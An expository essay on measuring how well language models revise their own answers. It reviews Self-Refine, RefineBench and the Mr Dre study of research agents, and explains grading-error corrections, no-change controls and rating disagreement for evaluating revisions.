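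In one case, a user expresses interest in playing table tennis, and the model replies that it's a great way to socialise and stay active. The model then criticises this reply for giving no information about the game and missing what the user needs. Its revised reply mentions quick reflexes and hand-eye coordination, and asks whether the user has played before.

On mathematics the method made almost no difference, but on tasks that depend on a reader's preference the gains looked huge. These are GPT-4's results on four of the seven tasks:

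| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Mathematics | 92.9% | 93.1% |

Only the mathematics row shows the share of correct answers. In the other three, judges chose between the two versions, so each figure appears to be the share of comparisons that a version won. Two equally good sets of replies would have scored 50% each. The 49-point difference for conversation is therefore a difference in how often each version won, and it doesn't mean that quality tripled.

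Some of the judges were people who didn't know which version was which. GPT-4 also judged the versions, and Madaan and colleagues report that its preferences correlated with the human ones at 68% to 82%. The human comparisons matter because a model can overrate revisions it helped to produce, as GPT-3.5 did in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment.

The mathematics result arose because ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which gave it nothing to act on. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

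More specific criticism also helped on the other tasks. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and zero with none. On acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 56.4, 54.0 and 48.0, in the same order. But the model may have learned from the worked examples of criticism which qualities counted, such as being engaging. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in this study's word-inclusion task, where the first prompt had left out a requirement.

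### Marking open-ended answers with checklists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *REFINEBENCH* that about 10% of 159,134 user queries from real ChatGPT conversations asked for some kind of refinement. To measure how well models handle such requests, they collected 1,000 problems in 11 domains, each with a checklist of yes-or-no items (9.9 on average). The problems include essay questions from South Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, and hard problems in mathematics and science. Law and the humanities make up about a third of the set, and mathematics and statistics nearly half.

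Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates judged 96% of 854 sampled items appropriate. GPT-4.1 then marked every answer against its checklist. In a separate check, its marks matched human judgments 90% of the time.

Each of 34 models answered the problems and had up to four chances to revise. In the unaided version, the prompt was to stop if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine" and otherwise to continue. An answer passed only if it met every item on its checklist.

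| Model | Answers that passed: first version | Answers that passed: fifth version | Items met: first version | Items met: fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | 16.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
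| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.5% | 4.7% | 47.3% | 37.5% |

Across all 34 models, the pass rate changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that most models can't refine their answers unaided, but the answers changed more than the pass rate shows. The share of items met moved by between −10.3 and +6.1 points, sometimes in the opposite direction from the pass rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed more problems while meeting fewer items, which can happen when revision completes a few nearly perfect answers and damages more of the imperfect ones.

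Reasoning models, which reason at length before answering, did better on this second measure. Of the 21 reasoning models, 12 met more items after revision, eight met fewer and one met the same number. All 13 other models met fewer items after revision.

GPT-5's gain of 5.2 points may have little to do with better judgment. At first, it passed almost as many problems as Gemini but met far fewer items, so its failed answers must have been much worse than Gemini's. Its failed answers were also very poor when the researchers told it which items it had missed. By the fifth version, 79.0% of its answers passed and it met 81.1% of all items, so the failed answers met only about a tenth of theirs. A flawed essay would normally meet more than that. It is more likely that many of these answers were empty or cut short, since the researchers limited each response to 10,000 tokens. If so, another turn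 helped GPT-5 partly by letting it finish, just as a second attempt in the mathematics experiments sometimes produced an answer that the script could read.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how much can change while the pass rate stays almost the same. Lee and colleagues describe its changes as right and wrong answers, but the figures match the share of checklist items:

| Share of all items | From first to second version | From second to third version |
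|---|---|---|
| Met in both | 42.7% | 25.0% |
| Lost | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Gained | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Met in neither | 53.3% | 47.8% |

The first revision changed very little. In the second, R1's answers stopped meeting 43% of the items they had met and started meeting 14% of those they had missed. The pass rate barely moved, from 8.5% to 8.6%, so most of the lost items probably came from answers that had already failed. Later revisions were more stable.

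Lee and colleagues link R1's poor results to reduced reasoning. R1 used 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer, and by the third version it was mostly confirming that the previous answer was consistent. But the heavy losses came with the second revision, after reasoning had already dropped in the first, so shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

### Law and mathematics

Unaided revision helped some models on law questions. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, while both gained little in mathematics and statistics. One possible reason is that a bar exam answer can earn credit for each legal issue it covers. A model that notices a missing issue can add a paragraph without changing the rest, whereas a mistake early in a proof may invalidate everything after it.

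GPT-5 had the opposite pattern, with poor results in law and good ones in mathematics. The law set also has only 142 questions, so Claude's gain amounts to about 11 of them and Gemini's to about seven. The models ran with a fair amount of randomness, and some of these differences may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues had suggested that models might judge some qualities of writing better than they judge reasoning, but these results only weakly support that idea.

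### Naming what is missing

The models improved far more when Lee and colleagues told them which checklist items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one revision and to 98.4% after four. The researchers also tested an intermediate condition on two models, showing them the whole checklist without saying which items they had missed.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
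|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| After requests to refine | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| After requests with the whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| After requests that named the missed items | 94.7% | 69.7% |

For both models, the checklist alone improved on unaided revision by roughly two thirds as much as naming items did. Lee and colleagues infer that models can improve an answer but have trouble identifying what to fix.

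Another explanation is that the models didn't know what the examiners wanted. A checklist adds requirements that the question may only imply, and a model that had it from the start might have written a much better first answer. The researchers didn't test this, so it is impossible to separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of seeing the marking scheme. Kamoi and colleagues raised the same objection to earlier studies.

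Lee and colleagues also write that most large models exceeded 90% when given the missed items. Ten of the 16 commercial models did, but only one of the 18 open models, DeepSeek-R1, did. Llama-3.1-405B, another open model, reached 64.9%.

Even with this help, some models' revisions stopped meeting items that their earlier answers had met. Between its second and third versions, Llama-3.1-70B's share of items met fell from 83.4% to 81.7%, although more of its answers passed. Answers that met every item were probably not revised further, because there were no unmet items left to name. An answer key protected correct answers in the same way in the early mathematics experiments.

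In a further test, Lee and colleagues named items from only one half of each checklist. The models handled those items well but still struggled with the rest, so hints about some weaknesses evidently didn't lead them to look for others.

### Revising research reports

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to the rest of a long report when a user asks for one change. Its evaluation, Mr Dre, covers five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents answered 266 research questions, each with a rubric written by experts. GPT-4.1-mini graded each report, giving no credit, half credit or full credit for each rubric item. A report's *coverage* is the weighted average of these grades.

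After the first draft, each agent received one of three kinds of feedback:

- Content feedback asked for one rubric item that the draft had missed, in the words of an ordinary user.
- Format feedback asked for a change such as a glossary, bold type or more varied sentences.
- Reflection feedback said only "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

The *incorporation rate* is the share of requested changes that the agent made. For content feedback, a change counted as made only if the new version earned full credit on the requested item. The *break rate* is the share of rubric items whose score fell in the new version, out of those that had earned any credit in the old one.

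The agents mostly did what the feedback asked. Their incorporation rates were 90% to 94% for content and 86% to 99% for format. But they also damaged other parts of the report:

| Agent | Broken after reflection | Broken after content feedback | Broken after format feedback | Coverage after reflection, in points | Coverage after content feedback | Coverage after format feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
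| OpenAI | 14.9% | 29.7% | 14.8% | −2.1 | −5.9 | −3.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 20.5% | 34.3% | 27.8% | −5.9 | −10.1 | −14.5 |
| LangChain | 8.5% | 38.6% | 23.9% | +3.6 | −8.5 | −6.4 |
| Tongyi | 9.9% | 31.5% | 23.2% | −0.3 | −5.0 | −7.4 |
| DR Tulu | 11.4% | 23.5% | 14.0% | −0.5 | +0.3 | −2.1 |

The coverage figures are simple averages over the three collections of questions. Chen and colleagues give an overall break rate of 16% to 28%, which matches the range found by averaging each agent's rates across the three kinds of feedback. With content feedback alone, the range was 24% to 39%.

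An agent can make the edit a user asks for and still leave the report worse. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally important items and the draft earns full credit on 12. The user asks for one of the other eight, and the agent adds it. At the average break rate for content feedback, about 31%, the agent would also weaken nearly four of the 12 items that had earned full credit.

Specific requests did more damage than the vague request to reflect. When asked to reflect, LangChain's agent broke 8.5% of items and improved its coverage, but it broke 38.6% when a user asked for one missing item. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit more aggressively when given a specific target.

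Every agent's coverage fell after format feedback, which shouldn't have affected coverage. In one example, an agent received feedback to vary the sentence lengths in its report on the software company Palantir. Its revision had shorter, livelier sentences but left out a paragraph about the company's move from government secrecy to the stock market.

Part of the damage may come from agents writing a new report instead of editing the old one, because two independent reports on the same question would cover somewhat different items. Comparing the break rate with the differences between two such reports would show how much damage the revision itself causes, but Chen and colleagues didn't do this.

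To check whether the losses were real, two of the researchers reviewed 30 items that the judge had marked as satisfied at first and broken later. They agreed with about 96% of its verdicts on the two versions. This is reassuring, although they could see each verdict before deciding whether they agreed.

### Lost citations

Citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited pages support, also fell after content feedback. It dropped by 10 to 17 points for OpenAI's agent, depending on the question set, and by 4 to 6 points for DR Tulu. In one revision of a report about the AI company DeepSeek, an agent cut the source list from 34 entries to 20 and removed the citation markers from the text.

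Perplexity's agent was the worst case. Its faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points after reflection, mainly because 68% of its revised reports had no citations.

The percentage of supported claims in a report can fall even when their number rises. After reflection, LangChain's reports had 1.7 more supported claims on average but 10.6 more claims in total. The percentage fell because most of the additional claims were unsupported.

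### Repeated requests and attempted remedies

Chen and colleagues extended the test to four versions of each report, using 75 questions and asking the agents to add one missing item each time. Three agents gradually improved their coverage, while Perplexity's and Tongyi's agents made little progress or got worse. By the fourth version, the agents' coverage was 9 to 26 points lower than if they had made every requested change without breaking anything.

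Agents also undid changes the user had already requested. After its first revision, Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests made so far. By the fourth version, it satisfied only 66%, even though the earlier requests were still in the conversation.

Asking for several missing items at once raised every agent's coverage more than asking for one did, and break rates fell. A user with five complaints about a report would therefore probably get better results by sending them together.

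The researchers also tried two remedies. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, with an instruction not to rewrite the whole report. In the second, they gave the revision to a different model, Qwen3-30B, which could search the web but wasn't a specialised research agent. These were the results for OpenAI's agent with content feedback:

| | No remedy | Editing plan | Separate reviser |
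|---|---|---|---|
| Items broken | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| Change in coverage, in points | −3.7 | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| Change in citation faithfulness, in points | −22.2 | −26.3 | −30.4 |

Such remedies worked fairly well for coverage, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they aren't enough. The separate reviser cut the break rate by nearly two thirds and turned a loss in coverage into a gain. DR Tulu's break rate fell by a similar proportion, from 25.6% to 9.5%. An ordinary model made most of the requested changes with much less damage, which suggests that the agents' habit of rewriting was a large part of the problem.

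The remedies also barely reduced the damage from format feedback and didn't prevent the loss of good citations. When the feedback concerned content, the separate reviser made citation faithfulness worse for both agents.

A stronger model may not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's more expensive agent, based on o3, on ten questions. It broke 19.1% of items after content feedback, and its coverage fell by 11.3 points. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and both studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier.

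### How much the feedback gives away

In Tao and colleagues' mathematics experiment, models fixed 17% to 41% of their mistakes when told only that an answer was wrong. In RefineBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about two thirds of its failed answers in a single revision after being told which items it had missed. Because the feedback differed, these results don't show that models are worse at repairing mathematics than other kinds of text.

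But the feedback in the two experiments was very different. One RefineBench question lists eight numbered combinations, each pairing two species with a type of mimicry or warning signal, and says that exactly three are correct. One checklist item asks whether the response lists only the correct combinations, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8", so a model that received this item as feedback would have the answer.

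Suppose a model had answered 1, 4 and 7. This is how far different kinds of feedback would narrow the possibilities for someone who knew no biology:

| Feedback | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| "Improve your answer if you can" | 56 |
| "Your answer is wrong" | 55 |
| "Exactly one of your three numbers is wrong" | 15 |
| "Only 7 is wrong" | 5 |
| "The answer should be 1, 4 and 8" | 1 |

Tao and colleagues' feedback was of the second kind, while this checklist item is of the last kind. Some items reveal less. For a question about who played white in a chess game, the item checks only whether the response names the right player. Others fall in between. For a probability problem about a marble that jumps between numbered bins, one item includes the fact that the chance of escape is constant or linear over certain ranges, which gives the model the main idea of the solution but not the answer.

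The content feedback in Mr Dre usually contained the missing point. For example, one message was a request to explain how the S1 model shows that small, high-quality datasets can match much larger ones. An agent given this feedback has to find support for the point and fit it into the report, but it doesn't have to work out what was missing. An incorporation rate above 90% is therefore evidence that agents can follow instructions, but not that they could have identified the missing point themselves.

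RefineBench also contains evidence that the subject matters less than the feedback. Of its 1,000 problems, 484 are in mathematics and statistics. When Claude Opus 4.1 was told which items it had missed, it failed only about 16 of the 1,000 after four revisions. Even if all 16 were in mathematics and statistics, it would still have passed nearly 97% of the problems in those subjects.

A fair comparison would use the same model, the same number of revisions and equally informative feedback for both subjects. It would test three levels of feedback. The first would tell the model only that its answer had failed, the second would identify the part at fault, and the third would say what the answer should contain. Even the first level would be more informative for a model that gets 95% of its answers right than for Gemini, which failed 70% of the RefineBench problems at first and could have expected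 any given answer to fail.

The researchers would also need to mark the revised answers on some items that the feedback never mentioned, because otherwise a model could score well by adding what it had read. A second group of answers, written with the checklist from the start, would show whether revising helped more than having the extra information alone. The model would also have to keep revising answers that had already passed, because Mr Dre's results suggest that in long texts, keeping what is good may be harder than adding what is missing.

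## Measuring revision without a single right answer

A researcher with an answer key can see whether an answer changed and whether it became right, and the grading is almost always accurate. Essays and research reports have no answer key, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a change and what counts as success, and find out how often the grader is wrong.

The correction and corruption rates don't require a single right answer. Reitich asks for the same tasks before and after revision, one success rule for both versions, a fully specified revision procedure, and two marks that measure the same property. The success rule can be passing a test or the ruling of a panel that follows instructions written in advance.

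### What counts as a change

Nearly every essay changes when a model revises it, if only in its wording, so the share of outputs that differ is not a very useful measure of revision. Suppose a report on heating a house recommends a heat pump and puts the cost at £9,000. One revision makes the same points in shorter sentences, another raises the cost to £12,000, and a third recommends a gas boiler. A script that compares text would record a change in all three.

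The researcher can deal with this by listing the claims, recommendations and requirements that matter for the task. A revision then changes the substance only if it adds, removes or alters something on the list. Part of the list should come from the draft itself, because otherwise the researcher would not record the loss of a useful paragraph that the rubric might not cover, such as one on how noisy heat pumps are.

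A change of substance can make a report better or worse, or leave its quality unchanged. The new price may be a correction or a corruption. The new recommendation may be a correct-to-correct change, if both heating systems would suit the house. Researchers should report corrections, corruptions and correct-to-correct changes separately, because a model that often replaces one sound recommendation with another is unpredictable even if it never makes a report worse.

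### Partial success

Suppose a rubric has ten items and a draft meets seven. The revision adds two of the missing items and breaks one that the draft had met, so it meets eight. The researcher could record this in at least three ways:

| Rule for success | Draft, 7 of 10 | Revision, 8 of 10 | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten items | Fails | Fails | Wrong both times |
| At least eight | Fails | Passes | Correction |
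| At least seven | Passes | Passes | Right both times |

Unlike these records, rates for individual items show that the revision broke something. The revision supplied two of the three items the draft missed, a correction rate of 2/3, and broke one of the seven the draft met, a break rate of 1/7. The formula for the change in accuracy also works with items in place of answers: 0.3 × 2/3 − 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.1, the rise from 70% to 80%.

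The choice of threshold can also greatly change the measured corruption rate. Suppose that drafts initially meet all ten items on a rubric, and that revision breaks each item with a probability of 1/7, independently of the others. If a draft must still meet all ten items to pass, the corruption rate is 79%. If eight are enough, it is 16%. With a 30-item rubric and every item required, it would be 99%. Real breakages tend to cluster, which would make these differences smaller, but corruption rates from short and long rubrics still aren't comparable.

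The break rate also depends on how it is averaged. If one draft meets a single item and its revision loses it, and another draft meets 19 and its revision loses one, the break rates are 100% and 5%. These average about 53%, but pooling the items gives two broken out of 20, or 10%. Chen and colleagues average the rates of individual reports in Mr Dre, their test of research agents. This weights every report equally, which is reasonable, but only pooled counts fit the formula exactly.

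Items can also differ in importance. Suppose the broken item was a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, and the researcher gives it a weight of 4 and the other nine items a weight of 1. The draft then scores 10 out of 13, or 77%, and the revision scores 8 out of 13, or 62%. The revision meets more items than the draft but has a much lower weighted score. Because the weights can change which version scores higher, the researcher should choose them before seeing any revisions.

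Mr Dre gives partial credit, scoring each item 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are nine possible combinations of scores before and after revision. Its break rate counts a fall from 1 to 0.5 the same as a fall from 1 to 0. A full table of the nine combinations would let readers judge how serious the losses were.

A revision that gains items and loses none is better than the draft, whatever the items are worth, and one that only loses items is worse. Disagreement about weights matters only for revisions that gain some items and lose others, like the one in the example. A researcher can report how many revisions only gained items, only lost them, did both or did neither, and then have readers judge whether each revision is better than the draft, worse or equal.

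Rating a revision as better than, worse than or equal to the original avoids the arbitrary threshold that "right or wrong" needs. It also records improvements that still fall short of a pass and declines that don't cause a fail. But it doesn't show whether either version is good enough to use. A report that goes from one item to two counts as better even if it is still hopeless.

### How grading errors look like changes

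A grader that makes occasional mistakes can make unchanged outputs look corrected or corrupted. Suppose 1,600 of 2,000 outputs are acceptable, and the grader is right 95% of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable outputs. The "revision" leaves every output unchanged. The grader scores each output twice, and its errors the second time are independent of its errors the first time.

| Outputs | Number | Fail the first reading | Fail the first, pass the second |
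|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,600 | 80 | 76 |
| Unacceptable | 400 | 380 | 19 |
| All | 2,000 | 460 | 95 |

The correction and corruption rates should both be zero, but the revision appears to have corrected 95 of 460 bad outputs (21%). It also appears to have corrupted 6% of the outputs that passed at first, since 95 of those 1,540 fail the second time.

The pass rate stays at 77%, so the average alone would not mislead a researcher. The rates for each direction could, because they look plausible and give a break-even baseline, c/(c + γ), of exactly 77%. The researcher might conclude that the model had reached the point where revision stops helping, when the two errors had cancelled out.

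The false correction rate rises as outputs improve. If 95% of the outputs were acceptable, half of those that failed the first reading would be good, and the apparent correction rate would rise to 50%. Rubrics with many items also make false changes more likely. With the same error rate on each of ten items, there is a 63% chance that at least one mark changes between two readings of the same text.

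These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent between readings. If the grader misreads an unchanged output the same way each time, the output keeps its mark and no false change appears. If 80% of the grader's mistakes on the first reading recur on the second, and its overall error rate stays at 5%, the apparent correction rate falls from 21% to 4% and the apparent corruption rate falls from 6% to about 1%.

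Models used as judges vary a lot in how often they repeat their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 14 models as judges on two benchmarks that involve comparing responses. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, each judge's individual verdicts matched its own majority verdict at least 95% of the time. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that its most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The second measure is stricter, because a judge that departs from its majority in one run of three still matches it in the other two, but that can't explain a gap this large.

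Consistency also depends on what the grader is marking. In *Rating Roulette*, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 rated the coherence of summaries much more consistently than their fluency. A researcher therefore can't apply one consistency figure to a whole rubric.

A grader that repeats its mistakes produces fewer false changes, but that doesn't make it a better grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that models gave precise scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each judge. Averaging a judge's repeated scores for an essay would bring the result closer to the same wrong value. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore has judges score each response three times, and reports their agreement with themselves separately from their agreement with people.

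### No-change controls

Labour economists faced the same problem decades ago. The US government surveys households every month, and economists compare successive answers to count how many people find or leave work. If one interviewer wrongly records an unemployed man as having left the labour force, and the next correctly records him as still unemployed, he appears to have changed status twice.

Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, measured reporting errors using a second survey. Interviewers contacted some people again about a week later and asked about the same week as before, so any difference in the answers had to be an error. From one month to the next, 20.9% of unemployed people appeared to leave the labour force, while 16.1% appeared to do so when asked twice about the same week.

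The equivalent for revision is a *no-change control*, in which the grader marks the same output twice, or marks a reworded version with the same substance. The researcher then compares the apparent changes in the control with those after revision.

Rewording the text is a stricter control than having the model score the same text twice. Much of the variation in a model's scores comes from temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, and one judge became completely consistent. Such a judge would show no false changes on identical text, but a few different words might still change its verdict. Someone has to check that the reworded version has the same substance, since otherwise the control contains real changes.

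A reworded control can also reveal bias in the grader. If the grader prefers polished prose, reworded drafts will score higher than the originals, and some of the gain after revision may come from polish alone. Grading the same text repeatedly would not reveal this bias.

The second grader should not see the first mark. Poterba and Summers found that answers differed for more than 5% of people when the second interviewer could not see the first answers, but for only about 3% when the interviewer could. They suspected that some interviewers had used the earlier answers as a guide.

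### Correcting for known error rates

Experts can mark a sample of the outputs to show how often the grader is wrong. The grader's *sensitivity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails. If θ is the true share of acceptable outputs, then

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

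θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the earlier example, the formula gives (0.77 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 80%, the correct value. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. It requires a grader that does better than chance and, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out, a sample of expert marks that is independent of the outputs under test.

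The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates good outputs from bad. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Any error in the pass rate grows by a factor of 1/J, so an error of one percentage point becomes 1.1 points when J is 0.9 and 3.3 points when J is 0.3.

Corrections and corruptions need the same adjustment, applied to pairs of marks. In *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle*, Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023) made this adjustment for changes of occupation. They put the error rates for each occupation in a matrix, Γ, and the true moves between occupations in another, M. Errors affect both the old and new occupations, so the recorded moves are Γ′MΓ, where Γ′ is Γ with its rows and columns swapped. Inverting Γ recovers the true moves. They found that people who stayed in the same occupation had about a 20% chance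 of being recorded as having changed it.

With only two states, acceptable and unacceptable, no matrices are necessary:

1. Use the formula above to estimate the true share of acceptable outputs before revision, θ₀, and after it, θ₁.
2. Take the share of outputs that passed both times and subtract the product of the two pass rates.
3. Divide the result by J squared (or by the product of the two values of J, if they differ).
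4. Add θ₀ × θ₁. This gives the share of outputs that were truly acceptable both times.
5. Subtract that share from θ₀ to get the share corrupted, and from θ₁ to get the share corrected.

Suppose revision really corrects 120 of the 400 unacceptable outputs and corrupts 80 of the 1,600 acceptable ones. The same 95% grader would produce these results:

| | Truth | As graded | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
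| Corrections | 120 of 400 | 194 of 460 | 120 of 400 |
| Correction rate | 30.0% | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| Corruptions | 80 of 1,600 | 158 of 1,540 | 80 of 1,600 |
| Corruption rate | 5.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |

The grader's errors double the measured corruption rate. Subtracting the 95 false changes found in the no-change control would leave 99 corrections and 63 corruptions, both too few, because grading errors also hide some real changes.

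The adjustment works perfectly here only because the example satisfies its assumptions. The expert marks must be right, the error rates must be the same in the test as in the expert sample, and errors on the two versions must be independent. If the grader repeats its mistakes across versions, the adjustment subtracts false changes that never occurred. In the earlier example, where 80% of mistakes recurred and nothing had changed, it would put the share of corrupted outputs at −4.6%. A negative share is impossible, which signals the error, but a smaller violation could give a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

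If experts mark both versions of the same outputs, the researcher doesn't need to assume independence and can measure directly how often the grader's pair of verdicts matches the true pair. This takes more expert time, especially for corruptions, which may be rare in the sample.

### When errors depend on the version

A grader may also be less accurate on revised outputs than on drafts. Suppose revision lowers the share of acceptable outputs from 80% to 76% but makes the remaining faults harder to spot, so the grader correctly rejects only 70% of unacceptable outputs, down from 95%. The share of outputs it passes would rise from 77.0% to 79.4%. If the researcher adjusted both figures using the error rates measured on drafts, the apparent gain would grow from 2.4 to 2.7 points, even though the share of acceptable outputs fell by four points.

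*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem in comparisons between two models. Judges marked Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 had a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, so using one set of error rates for both was defensible. On biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, adjusting both models' scores with the same error rates gave the wrong model the higher accuracy, with high confidence.

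Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before trusting an adjusted comparison. For revision, experts would need to mark some drafts and some revised versions. The grader may still treat drafts and revisions differently if the confidence interval for the difference in J includes zero, because a small sample often gives such an interval even when J differs.

Another method, PPI++, adjusts the experts' figure rather than the grader's. Suppose the grader finds corruptions in 9% of the outputs in the expert sample and 7.9% of all outputs, while the experts find them in 5% of their sample. The sample seems to contain slightly more corruptions than the full set, so PPI++ lowers the estimate from 5% towards 3.9%, by an amount that depends on how closely the grader's marks follow the experts'. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed much better than the shared adjustment when the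 grader was weak. But it needs expert marks for each kind of output, and no adjustment can make a very poor grader informative.

### When competent readers disagree

In the tasks discussed so far, each output was either acceptable or not, even if the grader couldn't always tell which. On other tasks, competent people can disagree without any of them being wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons for this. The instruction may lack the context needed to show what the person meant (ambiguity), or it may use a concept with no precise definition, such as "stereotype" (vagueness).

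Researchers usually ask several people for one rating each and treat the most common rating as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this hides whether raters disagree or find more than one answer reasonable. Suppose 100 readers are asked whether a report is suitable for a general audience, and 60 say yes. Those 60 might be sure that it is and the other 40 sure that it isn't, or all 100 could think either answer is reasonable, with 60 happening to pick yes. If a revision changed the answer to no, 60 readers would object in the first case and none would in the second.

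Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone can't distinguish such cases, even if raters make no mistakes. They recommend asking each rater for a *response set*, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option has the same effect if raters are told to use it when both answers are reasonable.

Recording only one answer from each rater can change which grader a researcher would choose. In a case study with online comments, one of the recorded options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". If none of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the five judges tested. It matched the human decisions about which comments to filter 61% of the time, compared with 6% for Mistral Small. If 30% of them would have accepted "toxic", Mistral Small was best, at 84% compared with 55% for Claude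 3.5 Sonnet. The recorded ratings don't show which assumption is right.

The final version of this work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

A majority label is misleading about revision in two situations. If the share of readers who accept a report falls from 90% to 55%, a majority accepts both versions, so the revision is recorded as no change despite a drop of 35 percentage points. If the share falls from 52% to 48%, the revision is recorded as a corruption, even though acceptance has barely changed. Reporting the share itself avoids both problems.

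Small panels also add noise. If 60% of all readers would accept a report, a panel of three will accept it by majority vote 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree about the same unchanged report 46% of the time. If 95% of readers would accept it, the panels would disagree only about 1% of the time. Most false changes from small panels will therefore come from disputed outputs, so a no-change control is as necessary for human panels as for models. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating per item differed from the whole population's decision for 30% of items.

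Having the same people mark both the original and the revision helps, because a strict reader is strict about both. But readers can remember the first version, so each person should see the two in random order, without knowing which is the revision.

### Comparing two versions directly

Readers who can't agree on how good a report must be may still agree on which of two reports is better. Direct comparison is therefore most useful when readers have different standards but similar tastes. Two editors, for example, might set different bars for publication but choose the same draft. Comparison helps much less when readers want different things. If half prefer a short report and half a thorough one, comparing a report with a revision twice as long can only show that they disagree.

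An average can hide whether preferences vary by task or by reader. Suppose readers prefer the revision in 70% of all comparisons. Every reader might prefer it on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a developer should find out which tasks benefit. Or the same 70% of readers might prefer it on every task, in which case the developer might let users choose whether to have their drafts revised. The researcher can tell these cases apart by reporting the share of readers who prefer the revision for each task, and whether the same readers are always in the minority.

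A model judge's choice can also depend on which version comes first. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B gave very consistent verdicts when it repeated the same comparison on JudgeBench, but swapping the order of the two responses changed its verdict on 36.7% of the items. The figure was 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini and about 2% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers should run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

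Evaluations should report ties separately from improvements and declines. A procedure that improves 40% of drafts, worsens 35% and leaves 25% equal has the same net result as one that improves 5% and leaves 95% equal. The second is much safer, but the first might be very useful to someone who can pick the better version of each draft.

### A test that a researcher could run

To find out whether a revision protocol helps on an open-ended task, the researcher needs more than a draft and a revision. These versions would separate the main explanations for a gain:

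| Version | How the model produces it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| A | First draft | Starting point |
| B | Draft A reworded, with no change of substance | Shows false changes from grading |
| C | New drafts written without seeing A, with as much computing as D | Shows the benefit of trying again |
| D | A revised with no outside feedback | Tests unaided revision |
| E | A revised with feedback | Tests revision with help |
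| F | New drafts written with the same feedback as E and as much computing | Shows the benefit of the information alone |

If D is better than A but no better than C, the model could have gained as much by starting again. If E is better than D but no better than F, the benefit came from the feedback and not from having a draft to revise. Earlier experiments often lacked C or F.

A comparison at equal computing should count the computing used by critiques, searches and judges. If a revision uses as much computing as three drafts, the model writes three drafts in version C. The researcher then needs to choose among them using a method that would also be available in ordinary use, such as a model judge, and count the computing it uses. Choosing with the expert rubric would give version C an unfair advantage.

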